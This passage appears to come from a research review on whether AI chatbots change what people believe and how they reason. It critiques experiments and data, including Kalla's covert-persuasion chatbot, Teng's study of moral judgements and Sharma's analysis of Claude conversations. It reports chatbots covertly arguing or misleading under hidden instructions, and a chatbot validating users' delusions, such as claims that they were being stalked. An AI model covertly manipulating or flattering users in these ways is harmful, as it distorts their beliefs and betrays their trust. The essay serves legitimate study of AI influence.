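The conspiracy experiments came close to such a test. After GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a theory, the researchers avoided leaving participants misled by having the chatbot admit in a second conversation that it had misled them and rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, participants whose chatbot had argued against the theory kept their new doubts after its false claims were corrected. These results are consistent with people responding to evidence. But the correction always came last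 and explicitly identified the false claims, which rarely happens after an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. And because the researchers corrected the false beliefs immediately, we can't tell from these experiments how long those beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

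## Does AI change how people reason or only what they conclude?

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells Ruth that stoves produce most of her town's soot, and she believes it. If she still weighs evidence as she did before, she can correct her belief using the council's measurements. But if, after a year of using the chatbot, she now treats a few striking readings as typical or no longer looks for a second source, correcting her about stoves would not change how she reasons, and she would make the same mistake about traffic or a new incinerator.

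Most of the experiments described so far cannot show whether AI changes how people reason or only what they conclude. The writing-assistant studies measured people's opinions on the topic they had just written about. The simulated users of sycophantic chatbots reached wrong conclusions while applying Bayes' rule throughout, so their method never changed.

An effect that persists after people stop using the AI may be a sign that their reasoning has changed, but it is weak evidence on its own because changed opinions can persist too. For example, people who discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot still believed it less two months later. Transfer to questions the AI never discussed is better evidence, especially if those questions have only the required kind of thinking in common with the ones it did discuss. Transfer to a related topic proves little, because someone who learns that stoves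 produce soot may sensibly think worse of bonfires without reasoning any differently. Changed reasoning might also show up in how people search for and check information, for instance if they open fewer sources. This needs testing without the AI as well, because people who rely on a good tool while it is available may just be saving time.

### Learning a bias from a machine

The best evidence of transfer comes from Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a series of experiments with 1,401 people. The main one had three stages:

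1. Fifty people looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on new groups of faces, it answered "sad" 65% of the time.
3. Fifty new people did the task alone and then did 300 more rounds with the network. In each round they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs.

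The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If the answers had nothing to do with the faces and 53% of them happened to be "sad", a network trained to predict them would be right most often by labeling every face "sad". When the researchers trained a network on random answers with this slight lean, it did label every face "sad". When they trained one on correct answers with the same lean, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

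People in the third stage gradually picked up the network's bias. Working alone, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. When they worked with the network, the share of "sad" among their first answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of rounds to 61.4% in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer to the same faces, so they could not have been copying it and must have carried something over from earlier rounds.

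Glickman and Sharot repeated the third stage with answers from people who had learned the task from the first group's answers. They also swapped the labels, so some participants thought the network was a person and others thought the people were an AI.

| Source of the answers | Label | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "Sad" answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
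| Network | Person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11% | No significant change |

The top and bottom rows don't fairly compare an AI with a person, because the network was also more biased. It said "sad" 65% of the time, against about 55% for the people whose answers participants saw. The second row is more useful because it shows that people learned the network's bias even when they thought it was a person, though only about half as much. A human partner who was equally biased and consistent might therefore teach a similar bias, though probably more slowly.

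A second task tested whether people also learn from an accurate AI. 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right, first alone, then with three simple algorithms in turn. One algorithm was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made large errors in both directions. People again answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate. With the biased algorithm, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In longer follow-ups with 50 people each, both the bias and the improvement grew with practice.

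Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equal influence from both. This might make the bias harder to unlearn, since people have little reason to correct for an influence they think was small.

It is unclear whether these results show a change in reasoning. The learned bias carried over to new cases of the same task and made people worse at it. But judging faces in half a second involves little reasoning, and people may have learned only that "sad" was usually the better guess. Glickman and Sharot accept that learning from a source that seems more competent can be perfectly rational, so the participants' way of learning may have been sensible even though the AI was biased.

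The effect also appeared in a social judgement. In an experiment with 100 people, some looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Before and after, they picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from photographs of six people of different races and sexes. They chose white men 32% of the time before and 38% after, while a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly. People made the later choices without the AI, but immediately after seeing its pictures. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether any of the biases last.

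### Moral judgements after two weeks

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's effect on moral judgments lasts. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to judge eight questionable acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated it again.

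For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act, with hidden instructions to shift the person's rating. If the first rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, and if the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. For the other four acts, the controls, the chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 people rated all eight acts again.

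| Conversation | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed people's moral values and that the effect grew over the two weeks. The growth is doubtful, since the last two ratings did not differ significantly in any row. A more serious problem is that the first rating determined the direction of the argument.

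Ratings vary from day to day. If someone gives an act an unusually high rating on Monday, their next rating will probably be closer to their usual one, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a simple version is

expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which is 1 if people's ratings keep exactly the same pattern and 0 if the first tells us nothing about the second. Suppose the average is 5.6 and r is 0.75. A first rating of 7.48 would then fall to about 7.0, and one of 3.19 would rise to about 3.8, without any persuasion. That would account for about 70% of the two-week fall in the table and 40% of the rise. The value of r here is only an illustration, but the chatbot always pushed in the direction in which regression would move the ratings anyway. The control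 row can't reveal the problem because it mixes high first ratings with low ones, whose movements largely cancel out.

In a supplement, Teng and colleagues reply by splitting the control acts into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes of unrelated chat, while ratings of the acts that people had discussed with the chatbot did change. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of an immediate effect. Someone who has been chatting about pets can remember and repeat their first rating, whereas someone who has discussed the act will probably judge it afresh, which allows the rating to regress towards the mean. A neutral conversation about the same act would have been a better control.

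Teng and colleagues' reply is weaker on the two-week effect. Between the second and third ratings, scores for control acts that had started high also fell (p = 0.005), while scores for acts where the chatbot had argued for leniency held steady. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that persuasion lasted independently of regression to the mean. But the same pattern would appear if the chatbot had only brought forward a fall that would have happened anyway. Establishing a lasting effect requires comparing the total change from first rating to last between discussed acts and control acts that started equally high. The supplement instead compares the first rating with the second and the second with the third. For acts with low first ratings, the later comparison was not significant.

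Even a lasting effect would not show that people reasoned differently about morality, because they rated the same eight acts each time. Participants also said how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, which partly tests whether the effect spread. The chatbot's overall effect on punishment had disappeared after two weeks. Punishment ratings rose for the acts where the chatbot had argued for strictness, but regression to the mean could explain this too.

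### Accepting the answer

People can also change how they reason by reasoning less. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The paper contrasts this with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as when using a calculator.

The three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In a puzzle of this kind, a heater and its pipe might cost £110 together, with the heater costing £100 more than the pipe, and people have to work out the price of the pipe. The tempting answer is £10, but the correct one is £5.

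In the first experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

| Condition | Correct answers | Followed the chatbot when they consulted it |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 45.8% | – |
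| Chatbot would give the correct answer | 71.0% | 92.7% |
| Chatbot would give the wrong answer | 31.5% | 79.8% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles, so these averages understate its effect when they did. If we assume it had no effect otherwise, dividing the 14-point drop in the last row by the 53% of puzzles on which people asked for help gives a drop of about 27 points per consultation, from roughly 46% correct to 19%. The same calculation for correct advice gives a rise to about 92%. The chatbot's accuracy therefore largely determined people's accuracy when they consulted it.

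People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% for those who worked alone), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In later experiments, neither time pressure nor the combination of payment for correct answers and immediate feedback eliminated the pattern.

These results show how people behave when a chatbot is available, but not that they have lost the ability or habit of checking. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better source can be the best policy. Participants had no obvious reason to expect planted errors. Some may have read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing, and the experiment cannot easily distinguish them from people who copied the answer. People who made the tempting mistake with the chatbot might also have made it alone, so the drop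 in accuracy is more informative than the 79.8% rate of following bad advice.

The test itself has also drawn sustained criticism as a measurement, according to *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), which proposes a fresher one because people have seen the classic puzzles too often. Shaw and Nave assigned people at random, so this matters less for the comparison between groups. It matters more for the claim that the chatbot replaced deliberate thought, because someone who remembers that the answer is £5 doesn't need to deliberate.

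To show a lasting change, researchers would have to take the chatbot away and see whether people who had used it did worse than those who never had it. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research reporting that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI system's recommendations can become worse at diagnosis without it. But diagnosis is a practised professional skill, which may decline for different reasons than everyday judgement. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Nave worried that people will become increasingly reliant on AI, a prediction his experiments did not measure.

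### A comparison with ordinary search

If chatbots discourage thinking, people who research a topic with one should give poorer reasons for their views than people who use a search engine. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, publicly predicted this difference before collecting their data but did not find it.

One study randomly assigned each of 194 people one of four familiar debates, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments for and against, stated their own view and explained it. They then researched the topic with their assigned tool and repeated these writing tasks.

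Explanations written after the research could earn up to two points for coherence and two for the perspectives they mentioned. The search group averaged 2.85 out of 4 and the chatbot group 2.82 (p = 0.77). The chatbot group listed slightly more new arguments (2.77 compared with 2.58), but the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 mini did most of the scoring, but its scores for the explanations agreed perfectly with a researcher's on a sample of 20.

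This null result makes a large immediate loss of reasoning quality unlikely, because the reported margins of error are compatible with the chatbot group scoring at most about 0.28 points lower, roughly a third of a standard deviation. A smaller loss could still have gone unnoticed, particularly on such a coarse scale.

The experiment also tested something narrower than a habit of judgement. People used the chatbot for about eight minutes or the search engine for about five and a half, then immediately explained their view on the topic they had just researched. Most probably knew the main arguments already. The study had no group that used neither tool, so both tools could have affected reasoning equally. Yu and colleagues also cite a much larger set of experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants. People who learned from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than those who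 searched the web, and others were less likely to adopt the advice they then wrote. This is not evidence that they would reason worse about the next topic, but it suggests that a few sentences of explanation may not show everything people lose.

The results are compatible with those of Shaw and Nave. Once the chatbot supplies a puzzle's one answer, people may see nothing left to do. Explaining a view on school uniforms requires them to put reasons together themselves, whichever tool they used. Whether AI discourages thinking may therefore depend on how much of the task people still have to do after it answers.

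### When a conclusion becomes a method

The distinction between conclusions and reasoning is less sharp when the conclusion is about whom to trust. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives the example of someone who accepts a chatbot's opinion about which news sources are reliable and then forms many other beliefs by trusting those sources. The chatbot directly changed only one belief, but the person now uses that belief as a rule for judging new evidence.

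They define belief offloading by three conditions: the AI system's output is part of the reason the person adopts a belief, the person reasons with the belief or acts on it, and it keeps guiding them later and in other situations. They distinguish this from delegation, where someone asks an AI system to collect arguments but decides for themselves what to believe. Ruth delegates if she asks a chatbot for the case for and against a ban and then weighs it. She offloads if she opposes the ban mainly because the chatbot's answer was against it, and still opposes it at the next council election.

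The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Trusting a good newspaper for years also meets at least the last two conditions. Guingrich and colleagues argue that AI differs because it generates and frames claims that people wouldn't have produced on their own, but a persuasive teacher can do that too. Their most useful contribution here is to ask, without answering, whether people who use AI repeatedly start to give its reasons more weight than their own experience or what other people tell them. Such a change would affect every later question on which these sources disagreed.

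### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could separate changes in reasoning from changes in opinion by having an assistant make a particular reasoning mistake, then checking whether its users make the same mistake on a subject it never discussed with them. For example, the assistant could treat several reports of the same evidence as independent evidence.

For three months, participants would research low-stakes questions, such as which household appliance to buy, using one of three randomly assigned tools. Two groups would use versions of the same AI assistant, one that overcounts repeated reports and one that counts them correctly. A third group would use a search engine without AI summaries. Random assignment would prevent participants' initial views from influencing which tool they received, which would avoid the problem in the study of moral judgements.

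The researchers would then take the tools away and test everyone immediately and again three months later. For example, they might describe five news stories about a burglary that all rely on one witness, whose statement is twice as likely if the suspect is guilty. Starting from even odds, someone who counts the statement once would put the chance of guilt at 67%, while someone who counts it five times would put it at 97%. Participants would also research a new question on the open web, and the researchers would record how many sources each person opened and whether they traced a claim to its origin.

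| Result after the assistant is gone | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Mistakes only on questions the assistant had answered | Only conclusions changed |
| Overcounting on new subjects | Reasoning changed |
| Correct answers in the test, but less checking on the web | Habits changed, but the ability remained |

The experiment would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two groups. The group with the accurate assistant would be as important as the group with the faulty one, because people who worked with an accurate algorithm in the dots task became better at judging for themselves. A fourth group could receive the faulty assistant's analyses labelled as a human adviser's, to test whether people pick up a bad method more readily from a machine than from a person.

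## Do the laboratory effects appear in everyday use?

In a typical persuasion experiment, people agree to discuss a topic the researchers chose for several minutes. Ruth mostly asks her chatbot about recipes, homework and a dripping tap. Even if it were built to argue against a ban on wood stoves, it would have few chances to do so unless she mentioned stoves or the council. Researchers have to let people use a chatbot for their own purposes and follow them for weeks to find out whether those few chances change their views.

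### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports an experiment of this kind with 3,160 people. Joshua Kalla also worked with Chen on the survey experiments about college fees. He preregistered the new study and randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
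- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one conversation that openly tried to persuade the participant

| Influence | Shift in attitude (SD) | Shift on a two-option policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

If answers follow a bell curve, the covert chatbot would move someone at the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and the open conversation would move them to about the 64th.

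The covert effect may well be zero. If the three groups were about the same size, each had roughly 1,050 people, and chance could easily produce a difference of up to 0.09 SD between two of them. Adjusting for people's initial answers would narrow this margin. An effect as large as the 0.12 SD found for X's algorithm would be barely consistent with the result, and anything much larger is unlikely.

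Comparing with the unmodified chatbot also removes the main problem with the study of moral judgements, regression to the mean, because answers in both groups would move back towards the average in the same way.

These participants could change their minds, since the open conversation had an effect of 21 percentage points. That is close to the 20 points that Chen and colleagues measured for newer models in a survey experiment on a different policy. Unusual stubbornness or unshakeable views on this policy therefore don't explain why the covert chatbot failed. This fits Simon and Tadepalli's argument that getting attention is a major obstacle, but gives little support to the idea that people's convictions protect them once a conversation starts.

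### Rare arguments or weak ones

The covert effect may have been small because the policy seldom came up, or because the covert arguments had little effect when it did. As in the 2025 estimate by Chen and colleagues, the average effect is the share of people a message reaches multiplied by its effect on them.

If covert argument worked as well as the open conversation, an average effect of 0.034 SD would mean only about 9% of people had discussed the policy (0.034 / 0.36). If half had discussed it, the effect on those people would be only about 0.07 SD.

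These possibilities have different implications for Ruth. If the topic rarely came up, a slanted chatbot might still strongly influence the few people who regularly discuss politics with it, without this showing in the average. If the arguments were weak, even those people would be fairly safe. Covert arguments may well be weaker, because someone who wants help with a tax form may skip a remark about tax policy, and a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't press the point for ten minutes.

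Timing may also exaggerate the contrast. The open conversation came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade than that of a covert argument in the first week. If the open conversation's effect faded over a month as much as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD, which is still about four times the covert effect.

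Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make users have an openly persuasive conversation. This conclusion is convincing for a single policy that users seldom mention. Kalla's work is the best evidence so far against the fear that a company could quietly turn a country against a tax by altering its chatbot.

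The experiment does not test the other kinds of influence that worry people. AI summaries and autocomplete suggestions don't depend on a topic coming up, because the user is already reading or writing about it. When Ruth writes to the council about stoves, every suggestion she sees is about stoves. Social media feeds bring up topics themselves, which may be one reason X's algorithm had a detectable effect in seven weeks. We also can't infer much about sycophancy from the result, because Kalla's chatbot argued against people's views, while a sycophantic one supports them.

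Some users also start political conversations themselves. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a test of ChatGPT's political answers in the accounts of 167 people. The test took place around the November 2026 US midterm elections, in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent the same political questions from each person's account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated the partisan slant of each answer.

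ChatGPT rarely gave direct voting advice, even when asked for it. When users named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom they should have voted for, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. In a similar test before the election, it had done so in 2 of 576. With memory on, answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by 0.08 SD, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). These preliminary results suggest that ordinary ChatGPT seldom tries to win political arguments the way Kalla's open chatbot did. They don't show how often people ask such questions on their own, or whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

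### What a week of conversations contained

Kalla had to build a chatbot to test the effects of covert argument. Researchers can also study existing chatbots by analysing their conversations. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of potential distortion and rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

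| What the conversation could distort | Example of mild potential | Example of severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected | Claude confirms a delusion or provides made-up information |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on values | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
| Actions | The user asks about a minor decision, such as when to send a message | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

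They also rated four circumstances that might increase the risk: treating the chatbot as an authority, becoming attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, for example during a personal crisis.

Anthropic used its own models to classify the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, first filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. If it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that a distortion had happened. It then summarised the relevant behaviour, and software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

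The researchers compared the models' ratings with human ones. The filter kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe and missed the rest. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human rating. But rating a "moderate" conversation "severe" would still count as agreement on this test, so it doesn't show how accurate the count of severe cases is. False alarms also matter more when real cases are rare. Opus 4.5 found severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or 76 in every 100,000. If it had wrongly given that rating to just 40 harmless conversations in every 100,000, more than half of its severe ratings would be errors.

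Severe potential was rarer still for value judgements and actions, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. These averages include programming, which made up about 40% of use and carried little risk. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and less than 1% of those about software. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses a chatbot mainly to discuss her marriage.

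The patterns support the view that entrenchment is a real problem, at least in extreme cases. Where Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, it most often validated what the user already thought and rarely invented facts. In one group of conversations, it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were stalking the user. Most of the patterns became more extreme as the conversation went on, much like the loop in Chandra's simulations. But users usually sought this validation, and some might have held the same beliefs just as firmly without it.

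The ratings are less useful for judging subtle influence. The scheme counts biased information as moderate potential, but the model has to detect the bias from a single conversation. It would probably miss a summary that left out one important study, or a slant that appears only across hundreds of answers. Low rates of severe distortion could therefore occur with or without a small, widespread effect on opinion.

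### Why a transcript can't show that a belief changed

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that her neighbour is secretly behind the campaign for a ban, and it agrees that the timing is suspicious. She replies, "You've opened my eyes." Her reply doesn't show that the chatbot convinced her. She may have believed it for months, or a friend may have told her the same thing that morning. She may also have only been polite and dropped the idea later that day.

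To show that a chatbot changed a user's belief, a researcher would need to know what the user believed before and after the conversation, and what they would have believed without it. Users sometimes reveal their beliefs before and after in what they type, but a transcript can't show what they would have believed if the conversation hadn't happened.

Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which distortion seemed to have happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship, filing documents or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users did something that seemed not to fit their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They found no distorted value judgements, but could only detect these if users recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation.

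The researchers consider these figures probable lower bounds, with good reason, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. But the figures may include people who already held the belief and would have acted on it anyway, so they could overstate how often Claude was the cause. Even so, these cases deserve attention because losing a relationship or savings over a delusion is far more serious than a slight change in a survey answer.

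The evidence on change over time has similar limits. In conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate or severe potential appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have trusted AI more and brought it more personal problems.

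In the same kind of data, users gave more thumbs up to potentially distorting conversations. Ratings are therefore a poor way to detect distortion, although this finding covers only users who chose to leave a rating. The researchers also tested one of the models that score replies during training, which its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential for distortion.

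### Five days of personal advice

A single session might understate a chatbot's influence if people come to trust it more as they get to know it. Personalisation could add to that trust, since a chatbot that remembers a person's divorce may seem to understand her. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested both possibilities. On five consecutive days, each of 992 people had a 15- to 20-minute conversation about a relationship topic, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship.

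The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The first kept no information between sessions, the second received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life and personality.

Repeated exposure had more effect than personalisation on how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. Personalisation did affect some outcomes, including how people shared information about themselves and how receptive they were to advice. The study also found that seeking advice from AI can influence how willing people say they are to seek it from other people.

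The evidence about repeated exposure is weaker than the evidence about personalisation. Everyone used a chatbot, so changes over the five days might partly reflect growing familiarity with the daily questionnaire. The researchers also excluded people who missed a session, who may have liked the chatbot less. The comparison between chatbots is fairer, but the researchers planned the study to detect differences of about 0.30 SD, nearly nine times the covert effect in Kalla's experiment, so it could easily have missed smaller effects of personalisation.

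These results concern people's attitudes towards AI and advice, and do not show that the chatbot distorted their beliefs about their relationships. If people become more receptive with use, one-session experiments could underestimate a chatbot's influence on people who consult it daily about personal problems. Kalla's participants had eight weeks to get used to their chatbot, so familiarity alone does not seem to make occasional covert arguments persuasive.

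### Small effects and large numbers

People who worry about AI influence often reply that a tiny effect matters when millions of people use the same system. Suppose that an assistant has three million regular users and shifts their answers on a policy by one percentage point, as Kalla's covert chatbot appeared to do. Then

3,000,000 × 0.01 = 30,000 people

This is enough to matter in a close vote, but the calculation depends on the accuracy of the estimate used and on three conditions.

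First, the effect has to be real. With about 1,050 people in each group and opinion split roughly in half, chance could shift the difference between groups on a two-option question by about 4 points in either direction, before any adjustment for earlier answers. Applied to three million people, an estimate of 1 point is compatible with a range from about 150,000 people moving in the intended direction to about 90,000 moving the opposite way.

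The estimate also depends on how long the effect lasts. If only 40% of the effect remained after a month, the estimate would fall from 30,000 people to 12,000. Daily use might renew the effect, but Kalla's 1 point already reflects eight weeks of use, so it would be wrong to add another point for every further conversation.

Finally, the effect has to push people in one direction, or some of the changes will cancel out. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. With 1.5 million users on each side, 15,000 supporters would become opponents and 15,000 opponents would become supporters, leaving total support unchanged. If 60% of users had started out in favour, 18,000 would leave that side and 12,000 would join it, a net loss of 6,000. If users were evenly split and the chatbot always argued for the policy, the changes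 would not cancel out, but it could convert only the half who opposed the policy. At the same rate, it would gain about 15,000 supporters.

Sycophancy could do harm without changing the totals, by pushing each side towards more extreme views. We also can't tell from the totals whether people reason worse, since all 30,000 might have changed their minds because of an accurate and relevant fact.

The same arithmetic works better for rare but severe harm, where people's gains and losses do not cancel out. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. This figure counts conversations, not harmed people, and one person in a crisis may have many conversations in a day. Even if only a small fraction led to lasting harm, a company would have good reason to look for the people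 involved.

### What would settle the point

The most useful next experiment would establish why Kalla's covert chatbot had so little effect. Researchers could randomly ask half of the participants to do an ordinary task that involves the policy, such as drafting a letter to a representative. Within each half, some people would use a slanted chatbot and others an unmodified one. Assigning the task at random matters because people who bring up a policy on their own probably care more about it, so comparing them with people who don't would be misleading. If the slant strongly affected those who did the task, this would suggest that Kalla's small effect was due to rare exposure. Little effect even on them would be much better evidence that covert argument in everyday conversations is weak.

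A second experiment should test the tools people already use, with their ordinary biases. Volunteers could agree to let researchers vary their search summaries, their writing suggestions and how much the AI agrees with them for several months, without knowing which issues the researchers would measure. A group without AI features would help separate the effects of those features from those of ordinary reading and writing. The questions should cover many subjects, including some with checkable answers, so that researchers can distinguish a change of opinion from a loss of accuracy. The researchers would have to ask again after the experiment ends to find out whether the effects last.

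If the same volunteers shared their conversations, researchers could also test Sharma's ratings. They could randomly give some people a less sycophantic assistant and see whether it reduced both the rate of severe ratings and the number of false beliefs in later surveys. If the ratings fell but the beliefs did not, the ratings would be a poor guide to harm.

These studies should record actions as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, but notes that effects on attitudes and behaviour have not always matched in other fields. Someone might sign a petition after a chat without changing her view much, or change her view and never act on it.

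Consent is the main practical difficulty, because people who know exactly what a study is testing may behave differently. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines the persuasive tactics of covert AI agents in a Reddit field experiment that ended early. A longer experiment would be easier to defend if volunteers agreed in advance to some concealment and learned the details afterwards. But these volunteers might trust AI more than people who refuse, so the researchers would need to check whether the results differ between enthusiastic and reluctant users.

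## Is a distorted environment harder to inspect than another person's flawed argument?

Ruth's neighbour tells her that banning wood stoves would be pointless, because the council banned garden bonfires two years ago and the air is as dirty as ever. His argument is weak, and she can find that out in several ways. She can pick out one premise, that the air hasn't improved, and check it against the readings. She can look for a faulty step, and notice that stoves may produce far more soot than bonfires did. She can ask what he stands to lose. She can repeat the argument to her sister, who will hear much the same words, or ask a doctor what they think.

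Critics of AI-mediated environments say these checks work much less well on a feed, a summary or a string of writing suggestions. How far they are right depends on the tool and on who is checking.

### Six true findings out of twenty

Ruth can check premises and look for faulty steps only in the material she has in front of her. Suppose researchers have published twenty independent findings on whether stoves are the town's main source of soot. Ten support the claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and ten count against it, each with a ratio of 1/2. Together they multiply her odds by 2¹⁰ × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1, so if she starts at 50% and reads everything, she stays at 50%.

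Now suppose she asks an assistant for the evidence and it shows her five findings for the claim and one against:

new odds = 1 × 2⁵ × 1/2 = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 94%. Ruth can confirm that all six findings are true and check the multiplication. The answer includes a finding on the other side, which makes it look fair. The fault is in the rule the assistant used to choose six findings from twenty, and Ruth can't see that rule in the answer.

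She can't work out the rule from one answer either. An assistant that picked six of the twenty at random would produce a split of five to one or six to nothing, in either direction, about 14% of the time. A lopsided answer could therefore come from a biased assistant, a fair one, or evidence that really is lopsided.

Asking for the other side helps, but less than it seems to. Suppose Ruth asks for the best evidence against the claim and gets five new findings against it and one for it. She has now seen six findings on each side and returns to 50% confidence, which is correct only because the full evidence happens to be balanced.

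| Findings that exist | Findings Ruth sees | Her probability | Probability on all the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for, 10 against | 5 for, 1 against | 94% | 50% |
| 10 for, 10 against | 6 for, 6 against | 50% | 50% |
| 14 for, 6 against | 6 for, 6 against | 50% | 99.6% |

In the last row, asking both questions makes the evidence look balanced when it strongly favors one side. To avoid this, Ruth would need to see examples and know roughly how many findings there are on each side.

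The arithmetic would be the same if her neighbour had chosen the six findings. But she can discount his case because she knows he heats with wood, whereas she may not know which way the assistant leans. And if he searches all afternoon and brings back only two points, she learns that he had little to choose from.

### When nobody has a motive

Asking about motive is a quick way to guess how someone selected their evidence, but it works poorly when nobody intended the bias. In the philosophy lecture *Hostile Epistemology* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen studies how features of people's surroundings exploit the limits of their thinking, and argues that surroundings can be hostile without anyone intending it. People lay minefields on purpose, but thorn bushes evolved their thorns, and Mars is dangerous only because it doesn't suit humans.

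Nguyen also describes a middle case, in which a food company tries different recipes and keeps whichever sells best. The company may end up exploiting people's appetite for sugar and salt even though it was only pursuing profit. Similarly, training chatbots on users' approval can make them too agreeable. If Ruth asks who would want her to believe that stoves cause the soot, the answer may be "nobody", and she may wrongly conclude that the assistant's selection was fair.

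She can still ask how the company makes its money. The answer might help her understand why an assistant flatters her or a feed shows her alarming posts, but it is unlikely to help her work out which way a summary about wood stoves is slanted.

### Clarity as a signal to stop

A reader who could find the missing fourteen findings still has to think of looking for them. Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity* (2021), argues that people often stop looking because they feel that they understand. Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need a rough sign that they have thought enough. A feeling of clarity is a reasonable sign, because it often comes with understanding. But people can also feel clarity without understanding, and someone who doesn't care about accuracy can design ideas to produce that feeling.

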